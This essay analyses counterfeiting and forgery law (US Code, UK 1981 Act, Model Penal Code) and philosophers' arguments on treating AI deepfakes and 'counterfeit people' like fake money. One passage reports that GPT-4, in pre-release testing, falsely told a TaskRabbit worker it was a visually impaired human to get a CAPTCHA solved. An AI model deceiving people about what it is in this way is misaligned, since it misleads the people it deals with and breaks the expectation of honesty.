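# Liability for Knowingly Passing Off Synthetic Media as Authentic

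## The offences of passing counterfeit money and using forged documents

Uttering is the crime of passing, offering or using a counterfeit or forged thing as genuine while knowing it is not. Making the thing is a separate crime, so a person can utter a banknote or cheque that someone else forged. The question here is whether legislators could model an offence for AI-generated recordings on uttering, and whether it would deter people from presenting those recordings as real.

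Suppose a man finds an online video in which the head of his county's election office announces that voting will start a week late. The official is real, but she never said this; someone made the video with AI. The man knows it is fake, but he posts it to a local group with a caption saying it is real. An ordinary fraud charge fits him badly, because he did not make the video and is not after anyone's money or property. His conduct looks more like passing a banknote he knows is counterfeit.

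Synthetic media means images, audio or video that a computer has generated or materially altered, now mostly with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The election video is a deepfake, but an obviously artificial cartoon made with the same software is only synthetic media. "Passing off" here means presenting a fake as real. It does not refer to the civil wrong of the same name, related to trademark law, which a trader commits by selling goods as though they came from a competitor.

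The main American offences for counterfeit money are in Title 18 of the US Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which covers making it in section 471, uttering (passing) it in section 472 and dealing in it in section 473. The UK Parliament's *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981* covers both money and documents. The Model Penal Code's article *Forgery and Fraudulent Practices* is not itself law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, published the code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, and many copied it. Under all of these texts, a prosecutor must prove that the item was fake, that the accused passed or used it, and that the accused knew it was fake. The texts differ on whether the prosecutor must also prove an intent to defraud.

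### The thing

Counterfeit money must resemble genuine money. The Ninth Circuit's *Passing or Attempting to Pass Counterfeit Obligations*, a model jury instruction that federal trial judges in the western United States adapt, requires a counterfeit bill to have "a likeness or resemblance" to the genuine one. Parliament's test in section 28 requires the thing to be "reasonably capable of passing" for a real note or coin. This includes a note printed on only one side, and a genuine note or coin altered to look like a different one.

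Resemblance and intent are formally separate elements, but when a fake is poor, a jury may need evidence of intent to decide whether it resembles real money closely enough. In a passage quoted in *U.S. v. Hall*, Ninth Circuit judges considered some very poor, apparently unfinished notes from a defendant's possession. There was no evidence that he meant to pass them as real, and the judges thought this bore both on whether he intended to defraud anybody and on whether the notes were counterfeits at all.

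The test for documents is different. A forged reference need not resemble any particular genuine reference, because there may be none. Section 9 of the 1981 Act gives a closed list of the ways an instrument (broadly, a document) can be false. It can purport to come from a person who did not make it or authorise it in that form or in those terms. It can carry an alteration that the apparent author never made, or give the wrong date, place or circumstances of its making. Its supposed maker may also not exist. Lawyers summarise the list by saying that the document must tell a lie about itself. Viscount Colville of Culross, who introduced the bill in the House of Lords (1981), illustrated the rule with a job application. An applicant who overstates his qualifications in a letter has lied, but the letter is not a forgery, because he really wrote it. If he writes a reference and signs it as his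 old employer, the reference is a forgery. It is harder to say whether a synthetic recording can be false in this sense.

Section 224.1 of the Model Penal Code takes much the same approach. A writing is forged if it purports to be the act of someone who did not authorise it, to date from a time or place that is not the true one, or to be a copy of an original that never existed. The Code defines "writing" broadly enough to include any method of recording information, as well as money, coins, credit cards, badges and trademarks, so one offence covers what other codes split between forgery and counterfeiting. Parliament kept that split in the 1981 Act. A currency note is not an "instrument" under the Act, so a counterfeit £20 note falls under the counterfeiting sections, while a forged cheque falls under the forgery sections. Before 1981, as Colville told the Lords, the law treated false coins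 as counterfeiting but false banknotes as forgery.

The offences covering counterfeit money and forged documents don't fit a fake Stradivarius well. A violin is not a document, and in 1857 an English court refused to treat a painting with a false artist's signature as a forgery, according to *Forgery*, an online chapter of Ormerod and Laird's criminal law textbook, published by Oxford University Press. Section 224.2 of the Model Penal Code creates a separate offence for such objects. A person commits it by making, altering or uttering an object whose apparent value rests on a false "antiquity, rarity, source, or authorship", either with purpose to defraud or knowing that he is helping someone else commit fraud. According to the commentary to Hawaii's version, the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal simulation* (1972), such objects have value for what they are and not for what they represent.

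States have long included both sections in their codes. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Forgery* (1972) follows section 224.1 almost word for word, and *Simulating objects of antiquity, rarity, etc*, in PocketLaw's copy, does the same with section 224.2. The state's more recent deepfake offence draws on the same vocabulary.

### Passing it as genuine

Section 472 uses four overlapping verbs (passes, utters, publishes, sells) and also covers attempts at each. Uttering covers the earliest stage of a transaction. The Ninth Circuit has described an utterance as "tantamount to an offer", and Hawaii's statute similarly defines uttering an object as offering it, "whether accepted or not", with a representation about its origin. A customer has therefore uttered a counterfeit note even if the cashier inspects it and hands it back. Parliament's wording, "pass or tender", gives the same result.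 Under section 28(3), the note need not be passed or tendered as legal tender, so a dealer who sells a collector a fake of a withdrawn banknote can also be passing it.

A person can represent something as genuine without saying so. A customer who hands over a banknote as payment implies that it is real, but a police trainer who hands round a specimen marked as counterfeit does not. With money, the setting nearly always makes clear whether a note is being passed as genuine. The man with the election video wrote that it was real. Had he posted it without comment, a prosecutor would have had to show what the post alone conveyed.

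In *United States v. Jolly* (1888), a federal district judge in Tennessee pointed out that a person who takes a note knowing it to be spurious "would not be defrauded". This is the usual position in wholesale deals, where a printer sells bundles of counterfeit notes to people who know they are fake and will spend them. Congress covered these deals in section 473, which applies to anyone who buys, sells, exchanges, transfers, receives or delivers counterfeits. The section requires an intent that someone eventually take the notes as "true and genuine", rather than an intent to defraud the buyer. Parliament's equivalent, section 15(1)(b), covers delivering a counterfeit to another person with the intention that this person or someone else will pass it.

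### Knowledge

Section 472 does not mention knowledge, but in *United States v. Carll* (1882) the US Supreme Court read a knowledge requirement into an earlier statute with nearly the same wording. A jury had convicted Carll of uttering a forged government security to a New York bank, and the trial judge had told the jurors to convict only if they were satisfied that he knew it was forged. But the indictment alleged intent to defraud and not knowledge, and Justice Gray held that it therefore "fails to charge him with any crime". Gray reasoned that someone who utters a counterfeit he supposes to be genuine may fall within the literal words of the statute but not within its "meaning and object", because Congress had aimed at something like the old common-law offence, and knowledge was essential to that offence.

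Intent to defraud implies knowledge of the falsity when the accused made the forgery, but not when he only passed it. The judge in *Jolly* drew this distinction when he had to decide whether *Carll* also governed an indictment for making a forgery. A person may pass a forged instrument believing it good, but nobody can forge one with intent to defraud without knowing that it is false. The distinction still appears in federal jury instructions. The Ninth Circuit lists knowledge as a separate element of passing, while its instruction on making, *Counterfeiting*, lists only the act and the intent to defraud. Congress was more explicit about foreign securities. Section 479, *Uttering counterfeit foreign obligations or securities*, requires the accused to act "knowingly and with intent to defraud".

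Parliament left less to the judges here, specifying that the passer must tender something "which is, and which he knows or believes to be," a counterfeit. The note must be counterfeit, so a man who spends a genuine note believing it is counterfeit has not committed the full offence. The passer must also know or believe that the note is counterfeit. Someone who has concluded that a note is fake without having it tested meets this condition, but a cashier who was merely careless does not, however obvious the fake would have been to a colleague.

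### Intent to defraud, and offences that do without it

The American and British statutes differ most in what a prosecutor must prove besides knowledge. Section 472 requires an intent to defraud. Section 15(1)(a) of the 1981 Act does not, so a person who tenders as genuine a note that he knows to be counterfeit commits the offence whatever he hoped to gain.

With cash, the difference between the two rules rarely changes the verdict, since people who knowingly spend counterfeit notes nearly always want the goods. It could matter if a customer bet a friend that the barman would not notice a counterfeit £10 note, paid with it, and intended all along to swap it for a real one a minute later. He would have knowingly tendered a counterfeit as genuine, which meets every element of section 15(1)(a). An American jury would also have to decide whether he meant to cheat anyone. Judge Wiener of the Fifth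 Circuit, another federal appeals court, described the element as an intent "to cheat someone by making that person think" the notes were real. The customer certainly meant the barman to think the note was real, but it is much less clear that he meant to cheat him.

In *United States v. Saini* (2022), a case under a neighbouring federal statute on payment cards, the Ninth Circuit considered whether an intent to defraud requires more than an intent to deceive. The trial judge had told jurors that it means an intent to deceive or cheat. Saini argued that it means an intent to deceive *and* cheat, so the accused must intend to use the deception to get somebody's money or property. The Ninth Circuit agreed with him on this point but affirmed his convictions. If other courts apply that reading to a law against passing off recordings, the law will not cover the man with the election video, who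 wanted people to believe him but did not want their money.

English forgery law falls between these positions. To commit the offence of using a false instrument under section 3, a person must know or believe that the instrument is false. He must also intend that somebody will accept it as genuine and, because of that, do or fail to do something to that somebody's own or another person's "prejudice". Section 10 defines prejudice as a loss of property, a lost chance to earn or to gain financially, or a financial advantage given to somebody at the victim's expense. It also covers any act that results from a person's accepting the instrument in performing a duty, even if no money is involved. Colville told the Lords that someone who forges a pass to the public gallery, intending the policeman on the gate to let him in, is guilty of forgery. A practical joker who forges a letter to a friend,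 demanding payment of a debt that he knows the friend has already paid, is not guilty, because he does not intend the friend to act to the friend's own prejudice.

Parliament chose the word to replace a confusing set of rules. According to Colville, the Forgery Act 1913 made it a crime to forge 13 categories of document with intent to defraud, and 18 more with intent to defraud *or deceive*. For any other document, an intent to deceive was enough if the document was public but not if it was private. American states set their own requirements. Section 224.1 requires a purpose "to defraud or injure anyone", or knowledge that one is facilitating a fraud or injury by another person. In New York, an intent to "defraud, deceive or injure" is enough, according to the State Senate's published text of *Criminal possession of a forged instrument in the first degree*. The words "deceive" and "injure"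 matter a good deal for recordings, because a fake video can injure an official and deceive the people of a county without defrauding anyone.

| Provision | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Code § 471 | Making or altering US notes or securities | Intent to defraud | 20 years |
| US Code § 472 | Passing, uttering, selling, importing or possessing them | Knowledge (from *Carll*) and intent to defraud | 20 years |
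| US Code § 473 | Buying, selling, receiving or delivering them | Intent that someone use them as genuine | 20 years |
| UK Parliament, s. 14(1) | Making counterfeit notes or coins | Intent that someone pass them as genuine | 10 years |
| UK Parliament, s. 15(1) | Passing or tendering as genuine, or delivering for that purpose | Knowledge or belief; for delivery, also intent that someone pass them | 10 years |
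| UK Parliament, s. 16(1) | Having custody or control | Knowledge or belief, and intent to pass them or deliver them for passing | 10 years |
| UK Parliament, ss. 1 and 3 | Making or using a false instrument | Intent that someone accept it and act to a person's prejudice; for use, also knowledge or belief | 10 years |
| Model Penal Code § 224.1 | Forging or uttering a writing | Purpose to defraud or injure, or knowledge of facilitating either; for uttering, also knowledge of the forgery | Second-degree felony for money |
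| Model Penal Code § 224.2 | Making, altering or uttering a simulated object | Purpose to defraud, or knowledge of facilitating a fraud | Misdemeanour |

The federal maximum rose to 20 years in 2001, from 15 for making and uttering and 10 for dealing. A court can impose a fine as well as prison, or instead of it. The British figures are for trial on indictment, in the higher criminal court; a magistrates' court can give up to six months. The Model Penal Code grades forgery by the kind of document. Forging money, securities, stamps or share certificates is the most serious grade. Forging wills, deeds, contracts or other papers that affect legal relations is a third-degree felony, and forging anything else, such as a diploma, is a misdemeanour.

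Parliament also created lesser offences, with a maximum sentence of two years rather than ten, for making, delivering or holding a counterfeit "without lawful authority or excuse". These offences require no intent to pass the counterfeit. Lord Elwyn-Jones, a former Lord Chancellor, asked in the Lords debate why the bill made it a crime simply to make a counterfeit, since the Law Commission, the official body whose 1973 report led to the bill, had not proposed it. The offence shows how far legislators will go to protect money, since it treats the mere existence of a convincing false banknote as dangerous enough to require an explanation from its maker.

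### Why making, passing and possessing are separate crimes

The most obvious reason to treat making and passing as separate offences is that different people often commit them. A printer may never spend a note, and most people who spend counterfeit notes could not print them. If making were the only crime, a passer would escape conviction unless a prosecutor could prove he was the printer's accomplice. The evidence also differs, as the judges in *Carll* and *Jolly* recognised. The act of forging largely proves guilty knowledge, but a passer's knowledge is usually in dispute.

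Two English academics, Edward Griew and Peter Glazebrook, argued in 1970 that making a forgery should not be a separate crime. Forging a document rarely brings the forger anything by itself. It is preparation for a later fraud, and the criminal law mostly does not punish preparation until it becomes an attempt. Ormerod and Laird call this argument cogent, except in special cases such as banknotes and coins. The Law Commission rejected it because people in modern society must rely on the authenticity of documents as authority for what the documents state. Colville argued that forgers are "a special form of criminal" and so ought to have legislation directed at them. Ormerod and Laird observe that this reasoning is circular, which the Lords seem not to have noticed.

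The American drafters of the Model Penal Code gave a better reason in their note to section 224.1, citing forgery's special effectiveness in "undermining public confidence in important symbols of commerce" and in carrying out widespread fraud. On that view, a counterfeit note harms both the person left holding it and everyone who must then check genuine notes more carefully. However, the official comment on the Guam statute *Forgery; Defined and Punished*, which was copied from the Code, states that the law on theft, fraud and attempt has reduced the need for a separate offence, and that the Code's drafters kept it partly because the concept is "so embedded in statutes and popular understandings".

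The objection is much weaker against the offence of using a false document, because by then the fake is in front of its victim and preparation is over. Ordinary property crimes may not cover such use either. Colville's example was a person who uses a false document to get a driving licence. He gains something he should not have, but it is not money or property in the sense of the Theft Act. The offence of using, in section 3, was meant to cover him. It is the closest the older law comes to covering the man with the election video, but it still depends on somebody being induced to act.

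European Union law treats making counterfeit money as more serious than passing it. *Directive 2014/62/EU*, which sets minimum rules for counterfeiting laws in most member states, requires a maximum sentence of at least eight years' imprisonment for making counterfeit currency and at least five for passing it. American and British law each set the same maximum for both offences.

Possession is the offence furthest from any harm, and the case for punishing it is that police can act before anyone has been deceived. If they find a man with forty false notes in his coat, a charge of attempt may well fail. The Ninth Circuit's instruction requires a "substantial step" that shows the crime will happen unless something independent interrupts it, and "mere preparation" is not enough. Ormerod and Laird describe the same gap in England, with the example of a person carrying a stock of forged passports,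 credit cards or even Cup Final tickets. Congress closed the gap for money by including in section 472 anyone who keeps counterfeits "with like intent", and Parliament did so in section 16(1). New York's statute covers uttering and possessing in a single sentence with a single penalty. The Guam code, by contrast, dropped the old possession provisions and left such cases to the law of attempt.

Without a requirement of intent, a possession offence would make a criminal of a bank clerk who keeps confiscated notes in a drawer. For ordinary documents, the British criminalised only making, copying and using forgeries. Colville said there was no general offence of possessing a false instrument, "and nobody is suggesting that there ...". The 1981 Act does punish possession of a short list of false papers, including cheques and share certificates. Parliament chose papers that pass easily from hand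 to hand, that people accept without much checking, or on which they place special reliance, so anyone holding a forgery of one can be expected to explain why.

### A shopkeeper and a bad note

A shopkeeper in Belfast who takes a counterfeit £20 note from a customer and gives it out in change has passed a counterfeit as genuine. But she has committed no crime if she neither knows nor believes that the note is false. Under *Carll*, an American shopkeeper in her position would also have committed no crime.

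A machine at the bank rejects a counterfeit £20 note that a shopkeeper accepted in good faith, and the clerk, who should have kept it, hands it back and tells her why. She now knows that the note is counterfeit and that nobody will reimburse her, which the preamble to the EU directive lists among the harms of counterfeiting. Her liability depends on what she intends to do next. If she intends to take the note to the police, she has a good claim to a lawful excuse for holding it, though she would be wise to go promptly. In *Regina v. Wuyts* (1969), under the earlier forgery statute, the Court of Appeal considered the excuse of a defendant who had kept forged notes to surrender them but had not done so at the first opportunity. If she decides instead to spend the note, she is guilty under section 16(1) even before she tries to use it, though her intent might be hard to prove. An American shopkeeper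 would likewise be guilty of possession under section 472 once she formed an intent to defraud.

On Wednesday she offers the note to a wholesaler for a box of crisps. This meets every element of section 15(1)(a): the note is counterfeit, she tenders it as genuine by putting it down as payment, and she knows it is counterfeit. It makes no difference whether the wholesaler takes it. Section 472 also requires an intent to defraud, which she has because she means to get goods by making the wholesaler think the note is money. Under section 224.1 of the Model Penal Code, she has uttered a writing she knows to be forged, with purpose to defraud, and the offence is a second-degree felony because the writing purports to be money. She has not made anything, so section 471 and section 14 do not apply. If she had given the note to her nephew, told him it was counterfeit and sent him to the wholesaler,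 she would have delivered it for passing, which is an offence under section 15(1)(b) in Britain and section 473 in America.

Parliament plainly did not write the ten-year maximum for someone who unknowingly accepts a counterfeit note, then discovers it is fake and tries to pass the loss on to someone else. Article 5(5) of the EU directive allows member states to provide lighter penalties in such cases, including fines, so long as prison remains possible. The American and British statutes have no such provision and leave the matter to sentencing. In Northern Ireland, guidance from Judiciary NI gives a starting point of two months' custody for a first offender convicted after contesting a charge of passing a single note, with a range from a community order to three months' custody. For holding a single note with intent to pass it, the starting point is a community order.

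## The argument for treating fake people and recordings like fake money

In May 2023 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* that the law should treat fake people much as it treats fake money. By "counterfeit people" he meant AI systems that pass for human beings online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, a post on a philosophy news site, reproduces the main passages. As a list of premises, with the fourth left implicit in his text, the argument runs:

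1. Societies have always punished counterfeiting severely, because counterfeit money undermines the trust on which society depends.
2. AI now lets anybody make counterfeit people who can pass for real in many online settings.
3. Counterfeit people undermine trust in the same way, and they threaten freedom as well as economies.
4. The law should deal in the same way with things that do the same damage to trust.
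5. The law should therefore outlaw both making counterfeit people and "passing along" those that others have made, with severe penalties.

Dennett wanted AI companies to build technical markings into their output, with "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled them. He also wanted companies to be strictly liable for misuse of their products, "removing the need to prove either negligence or evil intent" (quoted in Schliesser, 2023, *Counterfeit digital persons*). Even a careful company would be liable under that rule. For companies, at least, Dennett kept the severity of counterfeiting law but dropped the requirement of knowledge, which is its main safeguard.

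John Danaher, a legal academic who discussed the essay on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, doubts that the comparison with money is central to its argument. He first reconstructs the argument as an analogy, then offers a version he thinks is truer to the text. In that version, anything that risks destroying democracy or freedom should be illegal, and counterfeit people carry that risk. They make citizens unsure whom they are talking to, the technology companies that control them can exploit the confusion, and citizens who can no longer cope may stop paying attention. If this is the real argument, it may justify some kind of regulation, but it gives no particular reason to copy the offence of passing counterfeit money unless the analogy also holds.

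The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari had raised similar fears a few weeks earlier in *The Economist*. His essay, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which Ynet republished, suggested as a first regulation that an AI should have to disclose that it is one. That July, at a United Nations summit in Geneva, he proposed a penalty. *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he wanted 20 years in jail for people who fake people, and for those who allow fakes on their platforms without effective countermeasures. The federal maximum for passing a counterfeit note is also 20 years. But Harari said he did not want to ban making bots, only passing them "in public as real people". An AI doctor would be welcome so long as patients knew what it was. His proposed offence is thus closer to uttering than Dennett's, which also covers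 the maker.

### Two kinds of fake

In *Nexus* (2024), Harari credits Dennett with proposing to outlaw fake humans as decisively as fake money. In the passage, which Goodreads reproduces, Harari writes that the law should prohibit deepfakes of specific real people and any attempt by a nonhuman agent to pass itself off as human. These are different deceptions, though writers often treat them as the same. Dennett did so himself in an essay about machines that pose as people, when he warned of the harm "such deepfakes" do to human trust.

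Harari's 2024 *New York Times* essay, *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, describes a machine posing as a person. During tests before its release, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The worker was wrong about whom he was dealing with, whereas someone fooled by the video of the election official is right that a man in his local group posted it but wrong about what the official said.

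Dennett's second premise applies easily to recordings, since AI lets people with no special skill make convincing video, but his third does not. He supported the third with the "intentional stance", an idea from his earlier work, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. He argued that people take this stance towards anything that seems to talk sensibly, and that even experts find the inclination almost impossible to resist. Harari's reasons also concern conversation. He argues that nobody can change a propaganda bot's mind, and that the longer a person argues with it, the more it learns about how to sway him. A video does not converse, so a case for punishing fake recordings needs other evidence of damage to trust.

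The conclusion fits recordings better than it fits counterfeit people. It is hard to say what "passing along" a counterfeit person would involve, because somebody has to keep the chatbot running and it has a new conversation with each victim. A video, like a banknote, can pass between many people after its maker has finished with it.

The objection that Dennett's critics raised most readily also drew on the intentional stance. He had long held that a system has beliefs if treating it as having them reliably predicts what it does, so some readers at Daily Nous asked how he could call any sufficiently convincing AI a counterfeit. Another commenter replied that Dennett had never equated a person with an intentional system, and that two systems could be equally predictable in this way though only one of them was conscious. Danaher also rejects the objection, adding that powerful people could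 use large numbers of artificial persons to manipulate everyone else even if those persons were real. This dispute about chatbots has no bearing on recordings, since nobody thinks recordings have beliefs.

### Why rulers punished counterfeiters

Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who had commented on a draft of Dennett's essay, disputes the first premise, arguing that it is not obvious that counterfeit money harmed society. In his view, it harmed the sovereign, who paid salaries in his own currency and needed to insist on receiving taxes in it. He adds that in many periods false money even helped trade, because gold and silver were scarce. Schliesser points out that the death penalty for counterfeiting disappeared in the nineteenth century, as power moved from sovereigns to parliaments and people.

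Tim Worstall, commenting below the post, distinguished two kinds of counterfeiting. In the first, someone makes coins out of cheap metal, and people who find out stop trusting coins. In the second, someone makes coins of the proper metal but outside the king's mint, which deprives the king of the share of the value he kept for running it. Both counterfeiters might hang, but only the first damages confidence in money. Danaher takes up the distinction and adds that rulers often debased their own coinage to pay for wars, which suggests that public trust was not their chief concern.

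This is a strong objection to premise 1 as a claim about history. It is weaker if the premise is about current counterfeiting law, because modern legislators can punish counterfeiters to protect trust, as the drafters of the Model Penal Code wished, even if medieval kings had other motives. But Dennett relied on the severity of the old punishments to show how grave an injury to trust can be. If kings hanged coiners largely to protect their revenue, the hangings are poor evidence of how grave that injury is.

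### Where recordings differ from banknotes

Worstall's second coiner makes coins with the full weight of silver, but they are still counterfeit because only the king may issue coins. Recordings have no equivalent, since nobody has a monopoly on issuing them. A video is genuine if a camera captured the event and nobody has materially changed the result, no matter who filmed it.

When someone disputes a banknote, the issuer can examine it and settle the matter. A prosecutor with the election video has no issuer to ask, and must prove what did or did not happen, perhaps from the official's own evidence, a forensic examination or files on the maker's computer. The issuer's monopoly also makes it reasonable to ban everyone else from making notes, as Parliament did, since honest people seldom need to. But film studios and satirists have good reasons to make synthetic video, so Dennett's ban on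 making fakes transfers badly to recordings. Harari's ban on passing fakes off as real transfers fairly well.

Banknotes are also interchangeable. One £20 note buys as much as another, so cashiers do not ask where a note has been, and they have to be wary of every £20 note when counterfeits are circulating. A recording shows a particular event, and people judge it partly by who posted it and whether anybody else saw the event. A fake video of an election official gives them a reason to doubt the next video of an official, but very little reason to doubt football highlights. The damage to trust is therefore likely to be more uneven than the damage from counterfeit money, and worst for the kinds of recording people would want to fake.

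When a bank refuses a counterfeit note, its last holder loses a known sum. That risk gives people who handle cash a reason to check it, and gives anyone stuck with a bad note a reason to pass it on. Someone who shares a fake video, however, keeps his own copy and loses some credibility at most if the fake is exposed. The people who suffer are those it depicts and those who acted on it, and they may never have shared it. The threat of loss therefore does little to make sharers careful, which strengthens the case for a legal penalty.

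A fake video can still do harm when everyone knows it is fake, whereas a counterfeit note is useless once exposed. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, describes a January 2018 post on a Reddit forum asking for a fake sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. "Everyone will know it's fake," the user wrote, "but his reputation will be done." Nobody seems to have made the video. An offence modelled on uttering would not cover someone who posted such a video and admitted it was fake, because he would not be presenting it as genuine.

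### Harm to a victim and harm to trust

Kadyrov would have been an identifiable victim, as are the people in most deepfakes of the kind Rini describes. She cites the security firm Deeptrace, which tracked 15,000 deepfakes on the web in summer 2019 and classed 96% as pornography. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) examines the harms of such fakes separately. If harm to the person depicted were the only reason to legislate, legislators could start from the law on defamation or sexual offences and would not need the comparison with money. That comparison adds something only if fake recordings also harm people who never see them.

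Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from what other people say. Rini argues that it is reasonable to rely on their word partly because people who testify falsely risk a reputation as liars or fools, and that recordings raise this risk. Sometimes a recording corrects a lie directly. Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew of the Watergate cover-up, until in 1974 he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official, resigned in 2018 after he denied sexually harassing a reporter and she released a recording from her phone.

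Rini thinks the indirect effect is more important. People are more careful in what they say about an event when they know somebody may have recorded it, even if no recording turns up. She calls the two effects together an "epistemic backstop". It works because viewers treat a recording almost as though they had seen the event themselves, whereas they treat a painting as only the painter's account. She fears that a run of public disputes over possible deepfakes will lead people to treat recordings like paintings, each only as reliable as the person who produced it. Witnesses would then have less reason to fear being caught in a lie, and listeners would have less reason to believe them.

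*The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (Fallis, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion using the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, on which a signal carries information about a state of affairs by changing the probability of that state. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that an election official has announced a late start to voting. If she did announce it, there is a 50% chance that a video of her doing so will reach him. If she did not, there is a 0.5% chance that a convincing fake will. After seeing such a video, he should be about 92% confident that she made the announcement. If the chance of a fake reaching him rises from 0.5% to 10%, the same video should leave him only about 36% confident, even if it is genuine. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) reports Fallis's reasoning that people have trusted video partly because it was expensive and slow to fake,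 and that they learn less from it once faking is cheap.

Fallis comes closest to supplying the missing support for premise 3, because on his account fake recordings lower the value of genuine ones. His account also gives a criminal offence a definite aim, which is to reduce how often people encounter fakes presented as genuine. Rini's account is less encouraging for legislators, because a few notorious disputes could cause the damage even if fakes were rare.

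One objection is that people have been faking photographs for well over a century and still mostly trust them. Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies in 1920. Rini replies that moving pictures grip people more than still ones do, and that AI makes it less useful to ask for more evidence. A second recording used to be good support for a doubtful first one, but a faker can now produce both. Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that the history of photographic manipulation offers real precedents, and that deepfakes look much less alarming when one sees how much trust in recordings depends on social norms. If he is right about the norms, legislators may have a better reason to create an offence than the one the alarmists give, because a rule against passing off fakes would support a norm that people already largely follow.

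None of these philosophers measured a fall in trust. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of research, describes an abundance of literature "speculating about the harms" of deepfakes to society. It does cite experiments in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their ability to do so. These experiments show that fakes can deceive viewers, but not that viewers have stopped believing genuine recordings. If anything, people who overrate their ability to spot fakes may be too trusting.

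How a legislature should draft the offence depends on which of the two harms it wants to prevent. If the aim is to prevent injury to a victim, a prosecutor should have to prove that the accused meant to injure or cheat somebody, as American forgery statutes usually require. If the aim is to protect general trust, proof that he knowingly presented a fake as real should be enough, as it already is for banknotes under section 15(1)(a) of the British Act. A trust-based offence would make it easier to convict the man with the election video, but it would also cover many hoaxers whose fakes do nobody any noticeable harm.

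Dennett went further than Rini or Fallis and argued from the loss of trust to the loss of democracy, which he said depends on the informed consent of the governed. Schliesser thinks this confuses an ideal with how democracies work. Voters have never been well informed, and parties, the press, interest groups and civil servants make up for some of what they don't know. This seems right, although several of those institutions rely on recordings. *Deepfakes and Democracy*, a 2025 paper, argues that reforms to make politics more truthful could leave it more open to disruption by deepfakes. Similarly, counterfeit notes are worth printing only where people trust money.

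Danaher also wonders why educated people are so afraid of counterfeit people. He cites early studies in which generative AI helped less skilled workers most, and suggests that a "cognitive elite" may fear losing its advantages. He acknowledges that this is speculation about motives and that it does not answer Dennett's other fears. It has even less force against an offence limited to recordings, because people want accurate information about matters such as when the polls open, whatever their education.

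### The risks of being too suspicious

Schliesser worries mainly that fear of deception could lead governments to overreact. Strict checks on who is human might require a surveillance society, and would destroy much of the openness that makes networks useful. In his essay, Dennett partly answers those who would rather teach people to spot fakes than pass new laws. Even if the teaching worked for a while, he wrote, the damage to trust would be enormous. That is plausible, because learning to suspect everyone is itself a loss of trust. But the argument counts against loud official warnings as well as against fakes, since both can make people more suspicious.

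When the public knows that video can be faked, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the "liar's dividend." Rini imagines Nixon saying that someone had made the tape with voice-editing software, which would have sounded absurd in 1974. She admits that, although she was no admirer of Donald Trump, she would have had serious doubts about a recording of him colluding with Russian intelligence if it had emerged in 2020 and he had called it a deepfake.

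In Gabon, the accusation that a video was fake contributed to a failed coup, even though the video was apparently real. President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and had been out of public view for months when he appeared in the video in late 2018. Some opponents said that it was machine-generated, and a few thought that he was dead. Bongo later reappeared, and Rini considers it unlikely that the video was a deepfake.

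Unlike someone who calls a real recording fake, a customer who calls a real banknote counterfeit can gain very little, and the issuing bank can soon prove him wrong. Counterfeiting laws therefore punish people who present false notes as genuine, but not people who call genuine notes false. A law on recordings that followed the same pattern would punish the man who passed off the election video, but not an official who really had announced the wrong date and then claimed the recording was AI-generated. On Rini's account, her lie does the same kind of damage as his.

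## Whether a synthetic recording can be a forgery

The word "forgery" has a narrower meaning in English law than in everyday speech, where it readily covers a fake video. Under the 1981 Act, a forgery must be an "instrument" that misrepresents what it is, such as a job reference falsely signed in a former employer's name. A court faced with a synthetic recording would have to decide whether a recording is an instrument, and then what it misrepresents about itself. The English cases closest to these questions concern a painting, baking powder, a savings account and computer passwords.

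### Paintings, wrappers and passwords

In *R v Closs*, an 1857 case about a painting with a false signature, the prosecution argued that the signature was in effect a certificate that the artist had painted the picture. Chief Justice Cockburn asked, "If you go beyond writing where are you to stop?" and wondered whether sculpture would be next. The court held that the signature was only an identifying mark. A year later, in *R v Smith*, the defendant had sold baking powder in wrappers much like those of George Borwick, a well-known manufacturer. The judges held that the wrappers were not forgeries. According to *Forgery and related offences* (Card and Molloy, 2016), a chapter of an English textbook, two of the judges reasoned that a wrapper is not a document.

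The painting and the wrappers could deceive a buyer, but the judges thought they were not the kind of thing that could be forged. The legal scholar Glanville Williams later suggested that a thing is not a document if it is meant to have some use besides conveying information or recording a promise. A gun stamped with a maker's name is therefore not a document. Recordings are more likely than paintings or wrappers to count as documents under this test, because most are useful only for the information they carry.

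The Law Commission thought that forgery law needed to protect only documents that carry two kinds of message, one about the document itself and one to be acted on. A cheque carries the message that it is a cheque and the message that the bank should pay a certain sum. A fake celebrity autograph and Borwick's wrappers carry only the first kind. The Commission's wording would have limited forgery to an "instrument in writing", but Parliament wrote "any document" instead. Ormerod and Laird note one academic's argument that the Act now covers the painting in *Closs*.

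In *R v More* (1987), More intercepted a cheque payable to M. R. Jessell, opened a building society account in the name of Mark Richard Jessell, paid in the cheque and later signed a withdrawal form in that name. The House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed his conviction for forging the form because it purported to come from the person who had opened the account, and it did. More had deceived the building society about his identity, but the form was not false about who had made it.

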